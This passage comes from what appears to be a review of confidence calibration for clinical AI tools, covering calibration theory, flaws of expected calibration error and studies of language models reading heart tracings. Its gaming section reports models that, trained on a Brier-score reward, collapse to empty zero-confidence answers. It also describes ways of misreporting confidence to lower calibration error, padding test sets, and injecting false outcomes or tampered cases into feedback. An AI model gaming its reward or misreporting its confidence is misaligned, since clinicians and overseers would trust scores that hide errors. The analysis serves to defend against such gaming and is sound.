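| 0.60 for the same 200, 0.10 for the 800 | 80 of 200, 20 of 800 | 0.0125 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.080 |

The third system overstates every risk, but it is still more useful than the first because it separates higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above 0.30, they will treat 80 of the 100 patients who will have the event if they use the second or third system, and none of them if they use the first. Recalibration would turn the third system into the second but cannot improve the first.

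In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) make the same point with a town where it rains every other day. A forecaster who announces 50% every day is perfectly calibrated. Another announces 75% on every rainy day and 25% on every dry day, which separates the two perfectly but is miscalibrated. Foster and Hart combine uncertainty and resolution into one quantity, *refinement*, which is how much outcomes still vary among cases with the same score. They conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

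### What calibration does give a doctor

Calibration is still useful. In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (2021), Foster and Hart imagine a traveller who hears a rain forecast in an unfamiliar city. If the forecast is calibrated, she can apply her own rule, such as taking an umbrella above 70%, without first studying the forecaster's habits. A doctor new to a hospital could use calibrated confidence scores in much the same way.

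They also describe a large online retailer whose buying team had learned to order more than its uncalibrated sales forecasts suggested. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced the old one, the retailer lost money until the buyers dropped the habit. A calibration agent could cause the same problem in a hospital. Doctors who have learned to discount an inflated 0.90 may keep discounting the score after the agent has lowered it to 0.75.

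*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) expresses the benefit of calibration mathematically, using *regret*, the amount by which a user would have done better with a simple fixed policy chosen in hindsight, such as treating everyone. If forecasts are well calibrated, average regret shrinks towards zero for every user who acts on them, however that user weighs harms and benefits. Forecasts optimised for one scoring rule, such as the Brier score, don't give every user this protection. The protection is modest, because a well-calibrated model may give every patient the same risk of 0.10, and doctors who act on it will then do only as well as the better of treating everyone and treating no one.

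The Brier score also can't show which of two calibrated systems is more useful. Suppose a fourth system displays 0 for 500 patients, none of whom has the event, and 0.20 for the other 500. Its Brier score is 0.080, worse than the second system's 0.0675. But an emergency department that sends patients home only when their displayed risk is below 1% could discharge 500 patients using the fourth system and none using the second.

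### Calibration without any knowledge

Always forecasting 10% requires knowing the base rate, but *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing it. For any sequence of outcomes, a forecaster who may randomise can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies in the long run. This holds with high probability over the forecaster's own random draws.

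A forecaster must randomise to guarantee calibration against an adversary who controls the weather. If the forecaster doesn't randomise, the adversary can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so it always rains after a low forecast and never after a high one. If the forecaster does randomise, the adversary may know the method and all past forecasts, but must fix today's weather before the forecaster randomly draws today's forecast.

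One proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice*, give a short version:

1. Fix the number of days, and let the forecaster choose only from a grid such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. Suppose Nature has to reveal its strategy first, including any odds it uses to pick the weather. The forecaster can then work out the true chance of rain each day and round it to the grid. Over many days, these forecasts will be nearly calibrated.
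3. The minimax theorem for games of this kind says that going second gives no advantage when both players may randomise. So there must be one randomised strategy that does equally well whatever Nature does, and the forecaster can use it without knowing Nature's plan.

This shows that a strategy exists but not what it is. Foster and Hart's 2021 paper gives a more concrete method, in which new errors tend to cancel old ones. Suppose there have been 6 more events than expected when the forecaster announced 0.70, and 3 fewer than expected when it announced 0.80. The forecaster now announces 0.70 with probability 1/3 and 0.80 with probability 2/3. If the event happens, the record at 0.70 gets slightly worse if 0.70 was announced, and the record at 0.80 gets slightly better if 0.80 was announced. If it doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. The probabilities are chosen to balance the two accumulated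 errors, so the expected worsening of one record and the expected improvement of the other roughly cancel, whatever the outcome. Foster and Hart suggest calling this "backcasting", since it improves the past record without trying to predict the next event.

In principle, then, software could produce well-calibrated probabilities of pneumonia without processing any X-rays. Hospital software is unlikely to work this way, but the theorem means that a good calibration record can't by itself prove that a system has any information about its patients.

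A harder test doesn't solve this if it still only compares forecasts with outcomes. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Sandroni about tests that give a verdict after a fixed number of cases and nearly always pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. For every such test, some randomised method can pass just as reliably without any knowledge of the outcomes. Requiring a Brier score below a fixed value avoids the theorem only by also failing forecasters who know the true probabilities. For a fair coin, the best possible forecast is 0.50 every time, which scores 0.25, so a cutoff of 0.25 or lower would fail it. Comparing a system with the base rate, or with a rival, on the same patients is more informative.

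Calibration that is guaranteed in the long run can also take a very large number of cases to reach. With several randomised methods, the calibration error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that this rate is the best possible in general.

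A clinical score may also break one of the theorem's conditions, because the doctor sees today's score before acting. If treatment above a threshold prevented every event, events would occur only when the score was low, as with the adversary's rain. Foster and Hart show that a weaker kind of calibration is still achievable in this case. It pools forecasts that are close together, such as 69.9% and 70%, and doesn't require random draws. But a calibrated score may not help patients. In the example of the thousand patients, the cautious update rule was almost perfectly calibrated, yet it did worse for them than a frozen score.

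### Calibrating without losing the ability to sort

A forecaster who adopts one of these methods has to throw away any real knowledge of the cases. Foster and Hart propose *calibeating* as a way to gain calibration and keep that knowledge. It replaces each score with the event rate in earlier cases that had the same score, and it can be applied after online Platt scaling.

For any sequence of outcomes, the corrected forecasts' Brier score ends up no higher than the refinement score of the original forecasts. The method would gradually change the third system's 0.60 in the table to 0.40 and its 0.10 to 0.025, and the Brier score would approach 0.0675. It would leave the Brier score of the system that displays 0.10 for everyone at about 0.09, because a single tally for all patients can't distinguish between them.

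The price is data. With N different scores and t cases, the Brier score can exceed the refinement by at most

N × (ln t + 1) / t

With ten possible scores, the permitted excess is 0.079 after 1,000 cases, nearly as large as the base-rate forecaster's Brier score, and 0.010 after 10,000. If the system displays scores to two decimal places, there are about 100 possible scores, and the permitted excess is still 0.10 after 10,000 cases. The method may do much better than its worst case, but it learns faster with coarse scores.

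In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) warn about relying on the Brier score here. The harm from each kind of error varies between decisions, so each decision in effect has its own scoring rule. Foster and Hart prove that forecasts calibrated under the Brier score are also calibrated under all bounded rules of the relevant kind, but that calibeating under the Brier score doesn't guarantee calibeating under those other rules. In their counterexample, one perfectly calibrated sequence of forecasts calibeats another under the Brier score but not under a different standard rule.

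The simple tally still works for rules whose penalties change smoothly with the forecast. That guarantee doesn't cover a yes-or-no treatment threshold, because the penalty jumps at the cutoff. A stricter version that tracks each combination of original and corrected score does cover thresholds, but it divides the cases into even more groups.

### Good error figures from scores that say little

Armstrong's programming tests show that a rule can do well on ECE without separating easy problems from hard ones, which is most of what a score is for. One rule tested against MARGIN ignores the model's stated confidence and displays its success rate over its last 200 answers, so at any given moment an easy problem and a very hard one get the same score. On BigCodeBench, with 18 models and no earlier history, this rule's ECE was about 4.3, compared with 13.0 for MARGIN, a difference of 8.76 points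 (95% interval 4.23 to 10.93). On the two easier programming benchmarks, Armstrong found no clear difference between the rules.

The rule distinguishes strong models from weak ones, but in a hospital that runs only one model, it would not help staff choose which answers to check. Its low ECE also depended on there being no earlier workload. It is one of the three rules with a 200-case memory that did much worse than MARGIN when the models moved from HumanEval to BigCodeBench.

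Better calibration also didn't reliably lead to better choices. Armstrong used the scores to weight the votes of the 18 models, which jointly selected one program for each problem. On HumanEval, MARGIN reduced ECE from 12.8 to 2.0, but the share of problems with a correct selection went from 94.5% to 95.3%, an inconclusive difference. On BigCodeBench, that share rose from 13.9% to 27.9%. These figures depend on how the vote resolves ties, which were very common with raw scores. Breaking ties at random makes the gain on HumanEval 8.8 percentage points.

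Calibration could do little to improve the confidence scores in one clinical study. Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026), in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, gave two general-purpose models 36 heart tracings from patients sent for emergency angiography. Angiography confirmed an acutely blocked coronary artery in 24 of the patients. Each model read every tracing five times, in separate sessions, and stated its confidence each time.

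| | Gemini 3 Pro | ChatGPT 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence when right | 93.9% | 75.1% |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 92.7% | 72.7% |
| Accuracy (majority of five readings) | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| AUROC for a blocked artery | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Brier score | 0.400 | 0.230 |

Gemini's median confidence was 95% whether it was right or wrong. A rule that sent every reading below 95% to a cardiologist would therefore miss at least half of the wrong ones. Rescaling could lower the average confidence from about 93% to the actual accuracy, but right and wrong readings would still have nearly the same score. A steeper correction would widen the small gap between their averages, but the scores would still overlap. The difference in confidence was statistically detectable (p = 0.038), but that doesn't show that a doctor could use it.

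Gemini also often gave different readings of the same tracing. Agreement between its five readings was only 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If three readings show a blocked artery and two don't, at least two of the five are wrong, however high their confidence scores. Disagreement between repeated readings might therefore be a more useful warning than the stated confidence.

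ChatGPT's Brier score of 0.230 also needs a better comparison than the one Akar and colleagues use, which is 0.25, the value for random guessing. Two-thirds of the patients had a blocked artery, so displaying 0.67 for everyone would have scored 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.222, which is better than ChatGPT's score. ChatGPT's AUROC of 0.81, based on the average of the five readings, suggests that it did sort the tracings to some extent, so recalibration might help it more than it would help Gemini.

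The tracings contained more information than Gemini extracted, since Queen of Hearts, a neural network built for this task, reached an AUROC of 0.96. But there were only 36 tracings, and the 95% interval for Gemini's AUROC runs from 0.40 to 0.83. The results also apply only to the versions available in February 2026, to tracings without clinical history, and to patients whom doctors already considered urgent.

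### Averages that hide groups

A system can know that some cases are harder than others and still lose that information in an average. Suppose it answers 90 easy cases, with a true accuracy of 95%, and 10 hard ones, with a true accuracy of 50%. The overall accuracy is

(90 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.50) / 100 = 0.905

Suppose an AI answers 100 cases, with a 95% chance of being right on each of 90 easy cases and a 50% chance on each of ten hard ones. If the screen shows 0.905 for every answer, calibration is perfect. But the hard cases account for 5 of the 9.5 expected errors, and a hospital that reviews answers scored below 0.80 will review none of them. Collecting more outcomes won't help, because they will only confirm the average of 0.905. Showing 0.95 for the easy cases and 0.50 for the hard ones would send all ten hard cases to a clinician.

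Bedford and colleagues note that risk scores for surgical patients can have the same fault. A model may discriminate well overall and still give inaccurate risks in particular subgroups. Van Calster and other colleagues set out a hierarchy in 2016 that helps to locate such errors:

| Level of calibration | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the overall event rate |
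| Weak | The predictions are also neither too extreme nor too modest overall (intercept 0, slope 1) |
| Moderate | Of patients with a predicted risk of 20%, 20% have the event, and likewise for every other value |
| Strong | The predicted risk is right for every combination of the characteristics that the model uses |

A model can be calibrated on average even when its predicted risks are badly distorted. In Bedford and colleagues' example of a calibration slope below 1, the predictions are close to 100% for patients whose observed risk is 75%, and close to 0% for patients whose observed risk is 25%. These overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in the average.

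"Calibration" usually means moderate calibration. Giving everyone the score of 0.905 meets this standard, as does giving everyone the 10% base rate. The 2016 paper proves that moderate calibration prevents harmful decisions, meaning that using the model is no worse than treating everyone or no one. It also argues that strong calibration is unrealistic, because it requires a completely correct model, and that pursuing it encourages needless complexity.

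Checking calibration in a few subgroups is a practical compromise, but it can miss errors, depending on which subgroups are chosen. For example, a system might display 0.80 for every patient when its true accuracy is 0.90 for younger women and older men and 0.70 for older women and younger men. If these four groups are the same size, the score is correct on average for women, men, younger patients and older patients, but it is off by 10 percentage points in each group.

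Foster and Vohra give a similar example in which two dry days alternate with two wet days. A constant 50% forecast matches how often it rains overall, on odd days and on even days. The error shows up only if someone checks the days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced *multicalibration* in 2018. As Armstrong explains, it requires the scores to be calibrated in each of a specified set of groups, which may overlap. The set could include women, older patients and older women. Multicalibration protects only the groups in the set, so somebody has to choose them, and the hospital has to record the characteristics that define them.

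Checking calibration within a small patient group takes a lot of data. Estimating an accuracy of 0.90 to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 138 labelled answers. If the group makes up 2% of patients, the hospital needs 6,900 labelled answers to get 138 from that group. At 20 cases a day, this takes nearly a year, even if every case gets a label. If the group's scores are spread evenly over ten levels, and the hospital wants the same precision at each level, it takes more than nine years, and the vendor will probably have replaced the model by then.

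Dividing the data too finely can make calibration worse, as it did in MARGIN. After the change from HumanEval to BigCodeBench, using ten confidence bands instead of three raised ECE by 3.1 points and twenty raised it by 6.9, while a single band did as well as three. Shrinkage reduces the noise, but it also pulls an unusual group's score towards the average, which is the error that checking the group was meant to find.

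### An error figure that depends on the bins

The ECE has a related weakness, since it averages within each score bin. Suppose a system scores 100 answers at 0.72 and gets 60 right, then scores another 100 at 0.78 and gets 90 right. With a bin from 0.70 to 0.80, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero. With bins half as wide, the same answers give an ECE of 0.12, because each group has its own bin and a gap of 0.12 between confidence and accuracy.

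Narrow bins have a different problem. Each holds fewer answers, so its observed accuracy varies more by chance. Even if a system's answers at 0.90 are right exactly 90% of the time in the long run, the observed accuracy in a bin of ten answers will differ from 0.90 by about 7 percentage points on average. With 100 answers, the average difference is still about 2 points. The ECE includes these chance differences as absolute values, so overestimates in one bin can't offset underestimates in another. A perfectly calibrated system can therefore have a high ECE in a small sample, and a vendor that reports an ECE of 0.03 from 10,000 cases does not necessarily have a better calibrated system than one that reports 0.06 from 200.

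At the extreme, each case would have its own score and its own bin. Foster and Vohra point out that the intuitive definition of calibration becomes meaningless if no forecast repeats, because a single outcome is always 0 or 1. Scores therefore have to be grouped, and whoever chooses the groups influences the measured calibration, deliberately or not.

Pooling different sources in one bin can also hide errors. Armstrong's ECE combines the answers of all the models in a test, so one model's overconfidence can cancel another's underconfidence at the same score. The same could happen if a vendor pooled several hospitals. Answers scored 0.80 might be right 80% of the time on average, but 90% of the time at one hospital and 70% at another, and doctors at the second could not tell this from the vendor's figure.

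## How the scores can be gamed

Gaming here means improving a system's confidence scores or calibration figures without making its answers more reliable. A vendor that pools results from its hospitals may accidentally hide poor calibration at one of them, but anyone who would benefit from a better figure could do the same deliberately. Gaming doesn't require dishonesty, because training a model on the wrong reward can have the same effect.

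The strongest evidence comes from language models trained on trivia, reading and mathematics questions. The evidence on doctors comes from a randomised experiment with written cases. Most of the examples about vendors, hospitals and outsiders are invented, so they show what could happen but not how often it does.

### Training a model to be wrong

A calibration agent such as MARGIN changes the confidence score after the model has answered, so it doesn't affect that answer. It does affect later answers if the vendor uses the logged scores and outcomes to train the model's next version. In reinforcement learning, the model answers many questions, a program gives each response a numerical reward, and training makes the highly rewarded kinds of response more common.

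Suppose the reward is the Brier score with a minus sign. The model gives an answer that has a chance p of being right and states a confidence q. The reward is −(1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. For any given answer, the best confidence to state is the true one, q = p, and the average reward is then

−p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p)

The average score is zero, the highest possible value, when the diagnosis is certain to be right (p = 1) and also when it is certain to be wrong (p = 0). If pneumonia has a 70% chance of being the right diagnosis, "pneumonia, 0.70" earns −0.21 on average. The useless answer "broken toe, 0" earns 0 for the same patient, because the diagnosis is certain to be wrong and a confidence of 0 is therefore perfectly calibrated.

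Adding a reward of 1 for a right answer changes the average to

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which always rises with p, so the answer most likely to be right now earns the most. The balance between the two parts matters, however. If the Brier penalty counts double, the average is p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below one half, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence again earns more than an honest attempt. Log loss has a similar problem.

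| Chance that the answer is right | Brier only | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + double Brier | Correctness + log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prove a general condition. At every level of confidence, the reward for a right answer must be at least as large as the extra calibration penalty it incurs compared with a wrong one. This extra penalty is never more than 1 for the Brier score, but for log loss it grows without limit as confidence approaches zero, so no fixed reward is large enough.

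### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues also took a language model that already answered 63% of a set of reading questions correctly and trained it further on the Brier reward alone. Its accuracy fell to 0%. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0.00.

Training the original base model with the combined reward produced an accuracy of 62.1% and an ECE of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 when only correctness was rewarded. The combined reward therefore greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy, although the ECE averaged 0.21 on six other sets of questions.

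Log loss caused the predicted collapse in a small artificial task. The model had to guess which of five options would come up next after seeing at most five earlier draws, and the instructions allowed it to abstain by giving an invalid answer with zero confidence. It abstained almost every time when the reward was correctness plus log loss, but when the Brier score replaced log loss, it attempted the task and was right 34.4% of the time. When Damani and colleagues used log loss on the reading questions, however, accuracy was 59.5% and they saw no sign of gaming.

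A partial collapse would be harder for a hospital to notice. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a smaller model on similar reading questions, from which they had removed some of the source texts, and measured accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
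| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the double Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the formula, since the chance of being right on a hard question is usually below one half. The same reward barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it to nearly zero on another, harder set. A clinical model with this fault would lose accuracy first on the patients who are hardest to diagnose. The hospital could detect the fault from falling accuracy or from a growing share of answers with a confidence near 0, but the ECE might well improve.

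Tan and colleagues set out three conditions for a reward that can't be gamed in this way. Higher confidence must raise the reward when the answer is right and lower it when the answer is wrong, stating the true probability of being right must earn the highest reward on average, and answers more likely to be right must earn more on average. Many formulas meet all three conditions. Some of them penalize slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and models trained on those tended to be more overconfident than models trained on the others. A vendor could therefore influence whether the remaining errors lean toward overconfidence or underconfidence by choosing among formulas that meet all three conditions.

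Another solution is to stop the reward from affecting the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer first, treats that answer as fixed, and rewards only the model's stated confidence. The paper compares this to a bet, in which a confident model wins more if it is right and loses more if it is wrong. Log loss can be used safely here because the model can no longer switch to a worse answer.

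Training the model on trivia lowered its ECE on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 0.448 to 0.115, while accuracy hardly changed (50.7% before and 51.6% after). AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66, so the scores went from nearly useless for sorting right answers from wrong ones to moderately useful. This is the closest of these experiments to medicine, but it used exam questions with an answer key, which doctors don't have for their patients.

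Later work has kept the combined reward. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, uses correctness minus the Brier score and adds the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes penalising the absolute gap between confidence and outcome instead of the squared gap. This penalty is meant to discourage inflated confidence, but it favours it. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.70 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while stating 1 gives only 0.30. If the model can adjust its confidence separately from its answer, training on this penalty would push every confidence above one half towards certainty.

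### Calibration measures that reward misreporting

A forecaster can sometimes lower its penalty by misreporting its confidence, even when its answers stay the same. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the real probabilities gets the lowest expected penalty, at least approximately, by stating them. The paper shows that ECE isn't truthful, using a sequence that repeats every three steps.

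In a medical version, patients arrive in groups of three. The first has a 50% chance of an event, the second certainly won't have it and the third certainly will. A system that reports the true probabilities displays 0.50, 0 and 1. After 300 patients, the number of events among the 100 who were given 0.50 will typically differ from 50 by about 4, which gives an ECE of roughly 0.013.

A system can get an ECE of exactly zero by displaying false risks. Suppose it correctly displays 0.50 for the first patient and then observes the outcome. If the event happens, it also displays 0.50 for the second patient, who is certain not to have it. If the event doesn't happen, it displays 0.50 for the third patient, who is certain to have it. Exactly half of the patients given 0.50 then have the event, but one patient in every three is given a false risk. The Brier score does detect this, rising from 0.083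 for a system that displays the true risks to 0.167 for this one.

This trick needs each outcome before the next forecast, so a 180-day wait for labels would prevent it. Blurring the scores is another way to game them, and it needs no outcomes. Suppose 50 patients have a risk of 0.40 and another 50 have a risk of 0.60. Showing each patient's true risk gives an expected ECE of about 0.055, due to chance alone. Showing 0.50 for all 100 lowers it to about 0.039, because some of the chance errors in the two groups cancel out. A vendor with a small test set could therefore report better calibration by giving doctors less information.

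Haghtalab and colleagues examined several calibration measures and found that nearly all of them can reward misreporting. The exceptions were scoring rules such as the Brier score, where honest forecasts get the best expected score. However, these rules also penalise correct forecasts of uncertain events, such as a 50% forecast of heads for a fair coin.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose the *subsampled smooth calibration error* as an alternative. It starts from a measure that treats nearby scores, such as 0.699 and 0.701, almost alike instead of sorting them into bins. It then averages that error over all possible selections of cases, where each case has a 50% chance of inclusion. In the three-patient trick, a false 0.50 cancels the error from an earlier patient, but the error remains in any selection that includes only one of the two. The researchers prove that an honest forecaster's expected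 penalty is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable penalty, so misreporting could still bring a small gain.

Random selection doesn't remove every incentive to misreport. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that U-calibration, a regret-based measure, can reward forecasters for exaggerating uncertainty, which subsampling alone can't fix. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) presents measures under which honest forecasts have exactly the lowest expected error, not just within a constant factor of it, when the analyst scores a fixed batch of forecasts together. Such measures would suit a hospital's yearly audit better than case-by-case updating.

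All of this is theory about forecasters who know the true probabilities. It also assumes the recorded cases and outcomes are fixed, but vendors and hospitals may be able to change them.

### Choosing the cases and the outcomes

A vendor with a well-calibrated product may win more contracts, and a hospital with fewer deaths than predicted may look better in a ranking. Both have some control over the record. The easiest thing to change is the mix of cases. Suppose a system scores 200 difficult cases at 0.90 and gets 140 right, an accuracy of 70%. The vendor adds 800 easy cases, also scored at 0.90, and the system gets 760 of them right. It is now right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and its expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.20 to zero.

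If the padded record also feeds a calibration agent, the padding changes the displayed confidence scores as well as the sales brochure. An agent that had learned only from the difficult cases would display 0.70 for them. After the padding, it displays 0.90, so a hospital that reviews answers scored below 0.80 stops reviewing the difficult cases.

Damani and colleagues found the same effect without anyone trying to cheat. When they trained a model only on correctness, almost all its confidence scores were between 85% and 100%. Its average ECE on the six sets of questions outside its training was 0.46, but it appeared well calibrated on one of them, CommonsenseQA, where the questions were easy enough for every method to get about 90% right. The researchers call this match between confidence and accuracy spurious. A vendor that tested only on CommonsenseQA could have published a badly misleading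 calibration figure without misreporting its results.

A vendor can also make a score look better calibrated by choosing which outcomes count. Suppose 1,000 answers are scored 0.85, and later tests confirm 800, contradict 140 and leave 60 unresolved. Leaving out the unresolved cases gives an accuracy of 800/940, or 0.85, which looks like perfect calibration. Counting them as wrong gives 0.80, and counting them as right gives 0.86. Any of these rules might be defensible if the vendor chose it in advance, but not if it calculated all three results and published the one it liked best. A sign of this would be an exclusion rule that changes between reports, or a share of excluded cases that grows as the reported calibration improves.

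Hospitals can also change how staff record illness. Risk-adjusted performance measures compare the number of deaths with the number a model predicts, given how ill the patients were. If 50 patients die and the model predicts 40 deaths, the ratio is 1.25. If staff record more existing conditions, such as lung disease or kidney failure, and the prediction rises to 50, the ratio drops to 1.00 although the same patients have died. More thorough recording may be an honest correction of poor notes, so the drop alone doesn't prove gaming. The drop would be more suspicious if recorded conditions increased while age, blood results and other measurements stayed the same.

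When a calibration agent adjusts scores, one department's recording can make the scores for another department's patients less accurate. Suppose two departments of equal size both have a true death rate of 5%. Department A starts recording every possible condition, so the model predicts 10% for its patients. Department B records illness as before, and the model correctly predicts 5%. The agent compares the average prediction of 7.5% with the observed rate of 5% and multiplies every score by two-thirds. Department B's patients now get a predicted risk of 3.3%, below their true risk of 5%.

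The motive in these examples is assumed, but the nine cases of changed measurement that Jenkins and colleagues cite are evidence that such changes affect calibration.

### Approval by habit

A doctor saves time by accepting the system's answer without checking it. If the calibration agent counts acceptance as success, this also raises the confidence score. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time and doctors accept all of its right answers. If they catch 70% of the wrong answers, they accept 86% of answers overall. If they grow used to the system and catch only 20% of the wrong answers, they accept 96% overall, and the agent raises the score by 10 percentage points although the model hasn't changed. If the model's accuracy then dropped to 60%, doctors would still accept 92% of its answers.

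In HetMedAgent, accepted answers also raise the threshold for review, so the same habit would reduce the number of cases that a clinician reviews. The habit would appear in the data as a rising acceptance rate and shorter review times, with no matching improvement in patients' later test results.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports an experiment that is indirectly relevant to it. In the experiment, 96 licensed doctors worked through ten written cases based on Chinese medical licensing exam questions. For each case, they made a diagnosis, rated their confidence and then saw a diagnosis and explanation from ChatGPT. They could change their diagnosis only if it differed from ChatGPT's. The doctors were in four groups, which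 differed only in what they read on screen about responsibility for the decision.

| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| The doctor is fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Doctor and AI share responsibility equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Responsibility prompts when doctor and AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling doctors that they shared responsibility equally made their confidence much less accurate than the control group's (a difference of 0.233, 95% interval 0.139 to 0.326). If the whole gap between their confidence and their accuracy was overconfidence, these doctors were on average about 88% sure of their diagnoses and right half of the time. The drop in diagnostic accuracy was inconclusive, with only 24 doctors in each group.

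Doctors in the equal-responsibility group and the group with prompts agreed with the AI's reasoning and changed their diagnoses more often than doctors in the other two groups. A calibration agent that learned from agreement would therefore have raised its score because of the wording on a screen. The first two groups had similar agreement rates, but one was right 49.6% of the time and the other 71.7%, so a high agreement rate could go with either good or bad diagnoses.

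Liu and Wu didn't measure automation bias directly, because they report agreement across all cases rather than separately for those where the AI was wrong. Ten cases in one session also can't show whether doctors become less careful over months. Liu and Wu warn that the prompts might lose their effect as doctors tire of alerts.

### False outcomes

Someone outside the clinical team might be able to enter false outcomes, for instance through a stolen account or a poorly secured connected system. False confirmations would raise the scores and let wrong answers through without review, while false error reports would lower the scores and give clinicians too many cases to check.

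How much damage this does depends on how heavily the update rule weights recent outcomes. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.60 and the record receives 25 false confirmations in a row. A running tally of 2,000 cases would rise only from 0.600 to 0.605. MARGIN's average for that band, with its learning rate of 0.04, would rise to 0.86. The heavy weight on recent outcomes makes MARGIN respond quickly to both real changes and false confirmations. It also helps MARGIN recover, since 17 genuine outcomes would remove half of the error.

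A steady stream of false outcomes is harder to recover from. If one in ten recorded outcomes is a false confirmation, both rules eventually settle near 0.64 instead of 0.60, and more data does not correct this. An error of 4 percentage points is small enough to look like ordinary noise, but the error could be larger in a group of patients with few genuine labels.

Some AI agents also store past cases and retrieve similar ones for each new patient. Tampering with a stored case could change the answer or the confidence score for the few patients who resemble it, while hardly changing the overall calibration figure.

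These are calculations and arguments, not reports of attacks on hospitals. But accidental errors in feedback have caused problems in practice. Damani and colleagues found that training could become unstable when the program grading mathematical answers made mistakes, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which the program could grade almost perfectly. Clinical feedback can rarely be limited to cases that can be graded so accurately.

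### When one agent's confidence feeds another

A distorted score can do more harm if another AI agent acts on it before a doctor does. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, built a system called MASCAL to study chains of agents answering non-medical questions. In one arrangement, an agent answers part of a question and passes its answer, its evidence and a probability of being right to a second agent, which searches further and gives the final answer. In another, the second agent reviews a complete answer and either keeps or changes it.

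During training, the second agent learns to search more or revise the answer more often when the probability is low. After training, the researchers either hid the probability or replaced it with a random number, and changed nothing else.

| Probability passed on | Handoff: accuracy | Handoff: Brier score | Mathematics review: accuracy | Mathematics review: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.0% | 0.195 | 78.7% | 0.082 |
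| Hidden | 50.0% | 0.304 | 77.4% | 0.165 |
| Random | 49.3% | 0.306 | 73.1% | 0.262 |

Replacing the probability with random numbers lowered accuracy by almost 10 percentage points in the handoff. Hiding the probability lowered it nearly as much, so most of the loss came from removing a useful signal. In the mathematics review, most of the loss came from the false numbers themselves. The second agent did almost as well without a probability as with the original one, but it made worse decisions when given random values.

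The second agent's own confidence also got worse. With random inputs, its Brier score was above 0.25 in both arrangements, which is worse than showing 0.50 for every answer. A calibration agent at the end of the chain could learn from outcomes to lower these inflated or erratic scores, but it couldn't restore the accuracy already lost. Fan and colleagues used random numbers, and an attacker who raised the probability only for wrong answers could plausibly do more damage.

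A hospital could cause a milder version of this problem with a well-meant update. Suppose the second agent has learned, from a badly calibrated first agent, to search again when the score is 0.90. If a calibration agent then lowers the first agent's inflated 0.90 to an accurate 0.70, the second agent may search far more than it needs to, or start rejecting answers it used to handle well. The final answers might get worse even though the first score is more accurate, until someone retrains the second agent on the new scores.

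## Checks on each update

A calibration agent doesn't have to send each new score straight to the screen. The hospital can treat the score as a proposal that has to pass several controls, in this order:

1. Staff check the quality of the outcome labels.
2. An alarm sounds if the current scores have become miscalibrated.
3. Software tests the proposed update against the current version on fresh cases.
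4. A limit caps how far one update can move a score.
5. A person approves or refuses the update.
6. A log records the decision and the reasons for it.
7. If the update turns out badly, the hospital returns to an earlier version.

The evidence on these controls comes from replayed hospital records, simulations and mathematical proofs. Nobody has yet shown that the controls improve patient outcomes.

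### Labels first

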